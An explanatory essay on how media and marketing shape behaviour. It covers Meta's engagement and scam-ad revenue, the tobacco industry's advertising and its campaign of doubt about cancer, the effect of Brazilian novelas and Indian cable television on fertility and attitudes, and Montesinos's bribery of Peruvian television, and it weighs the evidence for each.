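Meta can show people more advertisements when they spend more time on Instagram, whether or not they are glad they did. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for 12 weeks.

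For three weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, which cutting back can weaken.

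Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own phones. They reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, without being paid to. People who already used the apps only as much as they wanted would have little reason to set a limit. Allcott and his colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

The 16% reduction comes directly from the experiment, while the 31% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how people make choices and form habits. The higher figure is plausible, because a time limit that people can override won't remove a self-control problem entirely. But the participants had volunteered to have their phone use tracked, and the estimate covers several companies' apps, so it doesn't show how much of Meta's revenue comes from unwanted use.

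Meta reports growth in the time people spend on its apps as a success. Time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, largely because of better recommendations. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over teenagers' mental health and social media. The company may pay up to about $18.6 billion, which is less than four weeks' revenue.

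### Revenue from scam advertisements

Some advertisements harm the people who respond to them. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (November 2025), Reuters reported from internal company documents that in late 2024 Meta had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Another document estimated that Meta's platforms showed 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, which is about four for each daily user.

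According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software suspected fraud but was less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more to win an ad auction. The higher price was meant to discourage suspected scammers, but it also brought in extra money from those who kept advertising. People who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treated the click as a sign of interest.

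Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

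The $16 billion is therefore an uncertain estimate. The reported 95% threshold is better evidence of how Meta weighed fraud against lost business. A lower threshold would stop more scams but also block more honest advertisers, and Meta would lose revenue from both.

### The antitrust case

Users and advertisers can more easily reject Meta's terms if they have somewhere else to go. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC argued that Meta had bought its most dangerous rivals to preserve a monopoly in social networking, and it wanted Meta to sell them.

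Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that competition from TikTok and YouTube prevents it from exercising monopoly power, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*. Americans view content from friends for only 17% of the time they spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. They mostly watch short videos from strangers, which they can also find on TikTok.

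The ruling concerned competition for users, so it did not decide whether Meta has too much power over advertisers. A boot company can move its advertising budget to TikTok or Google, but it may lose some of the predictions that help it find customers.

The FTC appealed in January 2026, and one of its officials argued that the judge should have considered Meta's position over a longer period, not only at the time of the trial. Meta replied in August that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. In October the FTC again urged the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

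## Cigarettes: how marketing built a habit and defended it

Cigarette companies advertised heavily for most of the twentieth century, so researchers have had decades to study the results. American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, the peak year, according to the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007). The 1963 figure is nearly 12 a day for every adult, including those who didn't smoke. Infoplease's *Cigarette Consumption, United States, 1900-2011* gives figures for other years:

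| Year | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 |
| 1920 | 665 |
| 1930 | 1,485 |
| 1940 | 1,976 |
| 1945 | 3,449 |
| 1960 | 4,171 |
| 1980 | 3,851 |
| 2000 | 2,092 |

### Why smoking spread

Advertising was one of several causes of the rise in cigarette smoking. In the 1880s the Bonsack machine mechanised production, and the price of cigarettes fell by half. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, a history by the CDC, the US public health agency, also lists tobacco blends that people could inhale, the safety match and better transport.

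The Second World War also increased smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult rose by 75% between 1940 and 1945, which was about a third of the total increase up to 1963. The armed forces supplied soldiers with cigarettes, and men who served were more likely to take up smoking.

Addiction explains why people who started smoking kept buying cigarettes, and it makes new smokers very valuable to the companies. Someone who begins at 18 and smokes a pack a day for 40 years buys about 14,600 packs, so an advertisement can pay for itself even if it recruits few people.

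### Marketing to women and the young

More women began to smoke in the 1920s, when companies marketed cigarettes to them and social restrictions on women were loosening, according to the CDC history reprinted by CancerNetwork. In 1968 Philip Morris launched Virginia Slims, a brand for women. *Don't Blame the Smoker* recounts that its advertisements presented smoking as a hard-won freedom, like the vote. The company was linking its product to a value many women already held. More girls took up smoking in the late 1960s and early 1970s, as advertising for women's brands grew, but the women's movement was growing in the same years, so advertising may not explain the whole increase.

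Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, including some about young people. In 1981 Myron Johnston, a Philip Morris researcher, described teenagers as potential regular customers. In 1984 Diane Burrows of R.J. Reynolds wrote that younger adults were the only source of "replacement smokers" for those who quit or died. She noted that only 5% of smokers started after age 24, and warned that the industry would shrink if young people turned away from smoking.

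Tobacco companies have long said that they advertise only to win smokers from other brands. A company with that aim would still advertise to young people, because smokers tend to stay with their first brand. But Burrows was worried about the size of the whole market, which matters to a company that expects to gain from new smokers.

### Did advertising make people start?

In 2012 the US Surgeon General concluded that tobacco companies' advertising and promotion cause adolescents and young adults to start and continue smoking, according to The ASCO Post. Much of the research on this question consists of surveys. A review by the National Cancer Institute found 52 studies that surveyed people once and 16 that followed them over time.

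Studies that follow people over time show whether they noticed advertisements before they smoked, but not what made them smoke. In his critical review, *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking and Smoking?* (2010), Jon Nelson points out that these studies rely on young people's own reports of their exposure. A teenager who is already curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements for them. Henke and Fontenot reviewed the literature in *Why Advertising Does Not Cause Smoking Initiation* (2005) and sided with the industry.

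Television provides better evidence because some American cities got it years before others. The government caused these delays by stopping new stations during World War II and again from 1948 to 1952. *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?* (Thomas, 2019) uses them as a natural experiment.

Suppose one city got television in 1946 and a similar city got it in 1950. People born in 1930 had television from the age of 16 in the first city and from 20 in the second. People born in 1910 were already 36 or 40 when it arrived, and few people take up smoking that late. If the younger generation smoked more in the first city, but the older generation smoked equally in both, television probably caused the difference. Thomas applied this reasoning to about 100,000 people in 112 television markets, adjusting for the markets' size, income and number of veterans.

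Each year of access to television between ages 16 and 21 raised the probability of becoming a smoker by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Thomas found no clear effect at other ages. He estimated that television raised the share of smokers by 5 to 15 percentage points and had created about 11 million extra smokers by 1970.

He also used a later survey that asked people when they had started smoking. Women became more likely to start in the year television arrived and the year after, but not in the five years before. This method implies an increase of only 1 to 7 points, or about 4 million smokers. He found no effect on men, although the survey included fewer than half as many men as women. The evidence that television increased smoking is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it did.

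Thomas couldn't separate the effect of advertisements from that of programmes. The two were hard to tell apart anyway, since the host Arthur Godfrey chain-smoked his sponsor's Chesterfields on the air. Television's effect on smoking was much larger than the effect of television advertising on sales of established grocery brands, but Thomas measured the arrival of a whole medium, on which young people saw smoking for years. He calculated that cigarette prices would have had to fall by 29% to attract as many new smokers.

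### Evidence from advertising bans

Most studies that compare national advertising spending with tobacco sales over time find no effect. Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, attributes this to diminishing returns. Tobacco and alcohol companies spent 6 to 9% of sales revenue on advertising, compared with about 3% for the average American firm. When people already see cigarette advertisements everywhere, a few more make little difference. Studies that compare years of heavy and slightly heavier advertising will then find no effect, even if ending all advertising would reduce smoking.

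Advertising bans produce larger changes. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) compared 22 rich countries over 20 years, adjusting for tobacco prices, income and unemployment. Comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans had little or no effect. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption* (Blecher, 2008) extended the comparison to 30 developing countries and also found that bans help reduce consumption. A later review, in *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries*, estimated that a partial ban reduces the share of people who smoke by 1% and a comprehensive ban reduces it by 9%.

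Partial bans do little because companies move their money to advertising that is still allowed. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, the five major tobacco companies increased their spending on magazine ads from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976.

Reviews disagree about whether advertising bans reduce smoking. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control policies* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) examined four reviews of bans, none of which found clear reductions. A newer analysis, reported by Chadwick (2025), pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants and found that bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. If a quarter of the population smokes, 20% lower odds would bring the share down to about 21%. The analysis found no link between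 bans and quitting, which makes sense if advertising mainly leads people to start smoking and addiction keeps them from stopping.

The results of the pooled studies varied widely. Governments also tend to introduce bans when smoking is already becoming less popular, often together with higher taxes and health warnings, so the effect of the ban alone is hard to isolate. Comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking, but the estimate of 20% lower odds may overstate the effect.

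### Keeping smokers in doubt

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and Ernst Wynder and colleagues had produced tumours in mice with tar from cigarette smoke. Cigarette consumption fell in 1953 and 1954. In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met and planned a joint response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014).

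In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a well-known scientist, Clarence Cook Little, to lead it. Little publicly questioned the evidence against cigarettes. The industry paid for research intended to draw attention to other causes of disease, and insisted that statistics alone could not prove that smoking caused cancer.

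Someone who enjoys smoking, or can't easily stop, may need only a reason to wait for more proof of harm, so the companies didn't have to convince smokers that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product."

Many people remained unsure. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed that it did. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General had declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men, more than 60% of smokers still agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics", which was also the industry's argument. Smoking declined sooner among doctors, who were better able to judge the research. The share of doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964.

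The effect of the industry's campaign on smoking is uncertain because there is no control group of Americans who never encountered it. People also doubt unwelcome news without being prompted. But cigarette consumption rose every year from 1955 to 1963, while the evidence against cigarettes grew stronger.

Advertising money also affected what readers learned about smoking. After the broadcast ban sent more cigarette advertising to magazines, coverage of smoking and health in a sample of major magazines fell by 65%. In 1983 *Newsweek* published a 16-page supplement on personal health that did not identify smoking as a major hazard. The same issue carried 12 pages of cigarette advertisements, worth about $1 million.

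The companies also lobbied Congress. A 1965 law required cigarette packets to carry a warning, but only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In return, the law stopped the Federal Trade Commission from taking new action against cigarette advertising for four years.

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke, and had marketed to young people while denying it. She banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that out. The corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

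### Persuasion against smoking

In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded the government to apply the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising. This rule required broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues, so stations that ran cigarette advertisements had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The three national networks broadcast 1,300 of them in 1968.

Cigarette consumption per adult fell by 5% between 1966 and 1970. Stations stopped running the free anti-smoking messages in 1971, when the ban on broadcast cigarette advertisements removed their duty to air the messages, and consumption rose again. The messages may therefore have reduced smoking more than the broadcast advertisements increased it. But the public was also learning about the dangers from other sources, and the companies were moving their advertising to magazines.

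Later campaigns give better evidence, because young people saw more of the advertisements in some places than in others. The "truth" campaign began in 2000 with money from a legal settlement between the tobacco companies and the states. It told teenagers that the industry was manipulating them. In one of its advertisements, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters.

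Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared media markets where the campaign ran more advertisements with markets where it ran fewer. Smoking among the school students in the study fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. The researchers attributed about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign, which meant about 300,000 fewer young smokers.

The effect of anti-smoking advertisements seems to depend on their message and who sponsors them. Saffer and his colleagues found that students smoked less in places with more advertisements from state anti-smoking campaigns. Anti-smoking advertisements sponsored by the tobacco industry had no such benefit, and neither did drug companies' advertisements for products that help people quit.

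About 9% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2025, down from 42% in the mid-1960s, Stobbe (2026) reports in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*. Stobbe credits taxes, higher prices, smoking bans and changing social norms as well as public education. About 7% of adults use e-cigarettes, including some who also smoke cigarettes. The Trump administration has eliminated the federal office that ran the national anti-smoking campaign.

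### Does marketing create wants?

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich countries production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. He reasoned that if people want a product only because its maker persuaded them to, producing more of it doesn't necessarily make them better off.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody is born wanting to hear a symphony or read a novel, but that doesn't make music or literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence consumers, but he thought no single producer could determine what people wanted, because each had to compete with many others.

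George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, income and knowledge. On this view, a new smoker has always wanted something such as relaxation or social standing, and advertising changes what he believes cigarettes will do for him.

Becker and Kevin Murphy gave advertising a different role in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). They treated it as a complement to the product, something that makes the product more enjoyable, as butter does for bread. A person's satisfaction is then:

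U = U(x, A, y)

- x is the number of cigarettes she smokes.
- A is the advertising she sees.
- y is everything else she consumes.

Maria's tastes, represented by the function U, never change, but more advertising raises the satisfaction she gets from an extra cigarette. Suppose a pack costs $5. She would pay up to $4 without the advertisements and up to $6 with them, because they make smoking feel glamorous, so she buys cigarettes only if she sees the advertisements. Advertising can also make her worse off in this model, for instance by making her feel dull without a cigarette.

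Galbraith was largely right about cigarettes. Television seems to have recruited people who would otherwise not have smoked, and comprehensive advertising bans reduce smoking, which they would not do if companies were only taking customers from one another. But his argument was about production in general, and cigarettes are unusually addictive. The industry's power also had limits. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* reports that the industry was still spending $8.2 billion a year on marketing in the United States in 2019, yet most children of smokers grew up to be non-smokers.

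Hayek's logical point still holds, because smoking would be just as deadly if people were born wanting to smoke. His faith in competition seems less justified. The companies competed to sell their brands but worked together to keep the public in doubt about cancer, so smokers could not escape this campaign by switching brands.

Stigler and Becker were right that knowledge matters, as the early fall in smoking among doctors suggests. But much cigarette advertising misinformed people, as when Old Gold promised "not a cough in a carload".

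Becker and Murphy's model is harder to test. If Maria starts buying cigarettes after seeing an advertisement, her purchases don't show whether the advertisement created a new want or complemented an old one. Their separate 1988 theory of rational addiction predicts more clearly that people who look ahead should respond more to a lasting price rise than to a temporary one. With Michael Grossman, they estimated that a permanent 10% rise in cigarette prices cuts consumption by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, so smokers evidently respond to incentives despite their addiction.

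That doesn't show that they made an informed choice to start. In 2015, 68% of adult American smokers told the CDC they wanted to quit. Becker and Murphy could answer that quitting is painful and that people often want things they aren't willing to suffer for. That answer is less convincing for smokers who started as teenagers, while the companies were telling them the danger was unproven.

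## Television drama in Brazil and India: how entertainment changed family values

Cigarette companies set out to create customers, but Brazilian television seems to have led people to have fewer children without anyone planning it. Between 1960 and 2000, Brazil's total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates) fell from 6.3 to 2.3. For much of that time, most Brazilians spent their evenings watching serials about people with very small families. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea tested whether the serials contributed to the fall.

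### Small families on the screen

The serials, called novelas, came almost entirely from one network, Rede Globo, which began broadcasting in 1965. La Ferrara and her colleagues analysed 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

Novelas showed small families partly because each one usually follows four or five families, and the cast would become unmanageable if each family had six children. In an earlier draft with the same title, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) explain that several writers also opposed the military dictatorship and used their scripts to promote new values, such as women's independence. According to La Ferrara (2015) in *Mass Media and Social Change*, Globo itself mainly wanted commercial success, unlike a government that writes schoolbooks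 to teach values.

Viewers noticed the contrast with their own lives. In a 1994 focus group, women used photographs and drawings to depict television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children.

### How Globo's signal spread

Globo's signal reached only 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, but 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. This gradual spread provided a natural experiment. Globo reached the most developed areas first, where women already had fewer children, so the economists compared changes in births and not their levels. In simplified form, their equation was:

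birth = γ × Globo + area + year + other characteristics

- Birth is 1 if a woman had a baby that year and 0 if she didn't.
- Globo is 1 if her area had the signal early enough to affect that year's births, and 0 otherwise.
- Area and year account for lasting differences between places and for changes across the whole country.
- The other characteristics include her age, marital status, wealth and existing children.
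- γ is the change in the probability of a birth when the signal arrives.

Suppose that 11% of women in one town have a baby each year before the signal arrives and 9.5% do afterwards. In a town still without the signal, the share falls from 12% to 11% over the same years. The share fell by 1.5 percentage points in the first town and 1 point in the second, so γ is −0.5 points.

This reasoning works only if births in the two towns would otherwise have fallen at the same pace. That is more plausible because governments used broadcasting licences to reward political allies. In the late 1980s, many licences went to companies linked to congressmen who later voted to extend the president's term. Births also didn't start falling faster before the signal arrived, but fell soon afterwards and stayed lower over the following ten years.

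### How much births fell

Globo's signal reduced a woman's probability of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, according to published results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a reduction of the same size. The economists attributed about 7% of the overall decline in fertility to Globo.

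A drop of 0.5 percentage points in a woman's yearly chance of giving birth adds up to 0.175 fewer births over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, or about one fewer child for every six women. That is 6% of the 2.9-birth fall in Brazil's total fertility rate between 1970 and 1991, close to the published estimate.

The effect on women who watched was probably larger than the average effect. Only 41% of households owned a television, on average, over the period. If only those households watched Globo, the effect per viewer would be more than twice the average, although many people without a set may have watched at a neighbour's house.

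Poorer and less educated women responded most. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest this is because these women had fewer chances to read about other ways of life or to meet people with small families. The signal had no clear effect on women under 25, but it lowered the yearly probability of a birth by about 0.9 percentage points at ages 25 to 34 and 0.7 percentage points at ages 35 to 44. This matches how Brazilian families shrank between 1970 and 1991. In both years the average woman had one child by age 24, but in 1991 women had fewer children after that age.

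More than nine-tenths of the decline must have had other causes. Fertility was already falling in the 1960s, when hardly anyone could receive Globo. Rising education explains a large share of the later fall, and more women were taking the pill or being sterilised. The government did little to bring about the decline, since it was more interested in populating remote border regions than in family planning, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal.

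### Did viewers copy the characters?

Television could reduce births without changing anyone's values, by giving couples something else to do in the evening. The economists therefore looked for evidence that the content of the novelas affected births.

Novelas appear to have influenced what parents named their children. In areas with Globo's signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. In areas without it, the chance was 8.5%. Novela names tend to be unusual, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Parents evidently paid attention to the characters and liked some of them, although naming a child after a character doesn't show that they wanted a family the same size as the character's.

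Other results link the characters more directly to births. The signal reduced births more among women within four years of the age of a main female character in that year's novelas. Births also fell more after novelas in which the heroine rose in society. The characters' ages and the plots varied from year to year, so a steady trend towards smaller families would not easily explain these patterns.

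A comparison with another network, SBT, is less convincing because it can't show that Brazilian novelas mattered more than television in general. SBT showed many Mexican and American programmes, and its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. But in areas without Globo, the 2008 draft's estimate for SBT was a fall of 0.4 points, nearly as large as Globo's effect, with a margin of error that included both zero and twice that figure.

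Novelas may have affected marriage too. According to The Communication Initiative, Chong said that the divorce rate rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points when the leading female character was divorced or separated. Globo replied that its dramas reflected the trends of the time and did not cause them. Writers probably did follow changes in society, but that doesn't explain why births fell in different places in different years, as the signal reached each one.

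### Cable television in rural India

The Brazilian census recorded births but not opinions. Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) used data on both from 180 villages in five Indian states. Jensen and Oster compared changes in the 21 villages that cable television reached between 2001 and 2003 with changes in the other villages.

After cable arrived, women thought it acceptable in fewer situations for a man to beat his wife, and they expressed a weaker preference for sons. They also reported more say in household decisions. More girls enrolled in school, and fertility fell, mainly because women waited longer between births. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education, and they brought rural attitudes much closer to urban ones.

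These are very large changes for such a short time. Jensen and Oster argue that the villages were not on different paths before cable arrived. But they did not study the programmes' content, so their results can't separate the influence of drama from that of news, advertisements or anything else on cable.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, mostly reproduced the results using the original data and computer code, but they raised several objections:

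- Cable had no effect on women without education.
- When they combined the survey questions in a way they thought fitted the theory better, the effect on acceptance of violence was smaller and the effect on women's autonomy was weaker.
- They worried that the study was too small to measure such effects reliably.
- They found errors and questionable assumptions in the data on school enrolment.

The third objection is serious because cable reached a whole village at once. Interviewing more women in the same 21 villages would not help much if those villages differed from the rest in some way besides cable.

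Jensen and Oster responded in detail. According to a World Bank blog that reviewed the exchange, the original study had no analysis plan filed in advance. Critics and authors can therefore each defend a different way of combining the answers, and readers can't tell which they would have chosen before seeing the results. The evidence supports the direction of the main findings better than their size.

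The result for uneducated women also conflicts with the Brazilian study, in which less educated women responded most. Uneducated women in the Indian villages may have watched less cable or found it harder to follow. The subgroup may also have been too small for an effect to be detected.

### Why a story may persuade better than a lecture

A novela's audience sees the same characters evening after evening, often as they fall in love, get rich or leave a bad marriage. When a heroine has one child, viewers see her small family as part of a life that many of them would like to have. She doesn't argue for small families, whereas viewers may distrust an advertisement's sponsor and can reject the claims of a campaign for small families.

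Drama may also work partly because many people watch the same show. If the whole country follows a novela, a woman who wants only two children can assume that her neighbours have seen small families on screen too, and she may worry less about what they will think. Entertainment can also have side effects outside the family, as it did in Italy, where it affected how people voted.

People who want to use drama for public health face a trade-off, because too much advice drives viewers away. La Ferrara describes it with a simple model, in which a viewer divides her free time between a programme and other activities:

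h = T × a/(a + b)

Here h is the time she spends watching, T is her total free time, a is the appeal of the programme and b is the appeal of everything else. Adding advice lowers a. It also raises m, the benefit of an hour of the programme compared with an hour of other activities. The total gain is then (m − 1) × h. The table gives invented figures for a viewer with six free hours and b = 1:

| Programme | Appeal (a) | Benefit per hour (m) | Hours watched | Total gain |
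|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure entertainment | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Drama with some advice | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mostly lecture | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The lecture teaches the most per hour but has less total effect than the drama, because so few people sit through it. The model assumes that persuasive content makes a programme less enjoyable. An admired heroine may avoid this trade-off, since viewers enjoy watching her for some of the same reasons they imitate her.

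### A drama made to persuade

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama made to teach young people about HIV and safer sex. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera tested it in a randomised trial in southern Nigeria, described in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*. The trial included 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations, according to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*.

Eight months later, those who had seen the series were twice as likely to get tested for HIV. They also knew more about the virus, and the women had fewer sexually transmitted diseases. The effects were stronger among viewers who said they were more involved in the story, which fits the idea that people learn from characters they care about. But involvement was not randomly assigned, and young people already worried about HIV may have found the story more gripping.

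The researchers also varied the social messages viewers received and the people they watched with. Neither made a significant difference, so the trial does not support the idea that shared viewing adds to a drama's effect. However, the trial used screenings, so it could not test the effect of a whole country watching the same serial.

The randomised design makes this the best evidence that a drama can change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about values. A viewer might get tested because she has learned where to go or how HIV spreads, without changing her values.

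### *16 and Pregnant*

The American reality series *16 and Pregnant* gave teenagers an example to avoid by following pregnant girls through trouble with their partners, lost sleep and painful births. According to La Ferrara, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded in 2014 that the show had significantly reduced teenage pregnancy. They also found that searches and tweets about birth control and abortion rose when the show was on.

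MTV broadcast the series across the country at the same time, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that received it with areas still waiting for a signal. Instead, they compared places where MTV had been more popular before the series began with places where it had been less popular. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner later challenged this comparison. They found that the same method showed an apparent effect years before the first episode, which suggests that teenage births were already falling faster where MTV was popular.

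The searches and tweets still suggest that viewers thought about contraception, but the effect on births is doubtful. The Brazilian result is more credible because births there did not diverge before the signal arrived.

### What people say, what they do and what they value

Survey answers can change before behaviour does. A woman who watches city dramas may learn that educated people disapprove of wife-beating and tell an interviewer that she disapproves too, even if nothing changes at home. Television can also make people more willing to report violence. In Nigeria, La Ferrara found more reports of sexual violence where the television signal was stronger, and she suggests that women there may simply have been more willing to talk about it.

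She also compared women with and without televisions in about 20 African countries. Those with a television were 11 to 15% less likely to accept each of five reasons for wife-beating, such as burning the food. They were no less likely to want another child. As she points out, households that own televisions differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't establish cause.

Signal strength is a better guide because it depends on transmitters and hills, not on what a family chooses to buy. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the share of Nigerian women who intended to have their daughters circumcised was 1.3 percentage points lower, and the share who were circumcised themselves was 7.6 points lower. Girls are usually circumcised in childhood, so what these women watched as adults can't explain the second difference. Places with good reception may have differed in other ways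 or had television for longer.

Births are more reliable evidence than survey answers, but researchers can't tell from them why a woman stopped having children. She may have come to believe that small families prosper, or her idea of a good family may have changed. La Ferrara acknowledges that researchers can rarely separate the effects of new information from those of new preferences. The Brazilian effect lasted for years and seems to have extended to divorce, as one would expect if values had changed. But Globo was broadcasting throughout, so the study can't show whether the change would have lasted without the novelas.

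## Peru and Italy: what television was worth to politicians

Brazilian governments rewarded political allies with broadcasting licences, while Peru's government of the late 1990s paid television owners in cash. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, was in charge of the payments and kept receipts for them. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and filmed many of the meetings so that he could threaten anyone who later turned against him.

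McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used Montesinos's records to compare how much he paid each group. He paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times as much as he paid a judge or a politician. McMillan and Zoido concluded that the news media, and television above all, were the strongest check on the government's power.

### What Montesinos paid

The records cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori elected for a third term.

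| Recipients | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 (all judges) |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million (all channels) |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those involved. Among the television channels, Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, and Channel 2 received $500,000. McMillan and Zoido describe Channel 5's payments as similar to Channel 2's, but they also list a $9 million contract with Channel 5, as large as Channel 4's.

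Montesinos also steered government advertising to friendly outlets, helped two channels refinance their debts and used his influence over judges to help another with a lawsuit. Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss two journalists. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

Channel 2's contract gave Montesinos full control of its news in return for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's news programmes before they aired. The channel needed his written approval to broadcast anything about candidates for president or Congress, or any programme that referred to politics even implicitly. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week.

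No court was likely to enforce such a contract, so both sides needed other reasons to keep it. A channel that broke the agreement would lose its future monthly payments. Each month the channel also gave Montesinos a letter of credit for the amount he had paid, and he destroyed the letter only when the channel had done what he wanted. Each side could also ruin the other, since both had committed a crime.

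### Why television cost more

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted them. But their channels were deeply in debt, which made them more willing to take bribes. McMillan and Zoido think bargaining power explains more of the difference between the owners' bribes and the judges'.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members and turn away anyone who asked too much. He recruited 12 to change parties and five more to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. But he had to buy the silence of every popular television channel, because any one that reported his crimes could undo what he had gained by silencing the others. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what silencing them all was worth.

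Television could also bring people into the streets together. Someone who reads about a crime in a newspaper doesn't know how many others have read about it, and one protester achieves little. Someone who sees it on the evening news knows that millions of others have seen it too. McMillan and Zoido express the result as the value V(M, J) of controlling the media and the judges:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

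- M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he doesn't.
- J is 1 if he controls the judges and 0 if he doesn't.

A politician gains something from controlling the media alone, and more if he also controls the judges. He gains nothing from controlling only the judges, because the public would learn what the judges had done.

This reasoning also explains why Montesinos spent less on newspapers. About 95% of households in Lima had a television, while *El Comercio*, a respected daily, printed 80,000 copies. He said on one of his tapes that he didn't care about a newspaper with so few readers.

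### The channel that he didn't buy

Channel N, a cable news channel owned by *El Comercio*, was the one private television channel that Montesinos never bribed. Most Peruvians couldn't afford it, and it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. Montesinos may have thought it harmless, or he may have known that its owners valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe.

In September 2000, two opposition congressmen obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. One was Luis Iberico, whom Channel 9 had taken money to fire. Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down, but they began showing the tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

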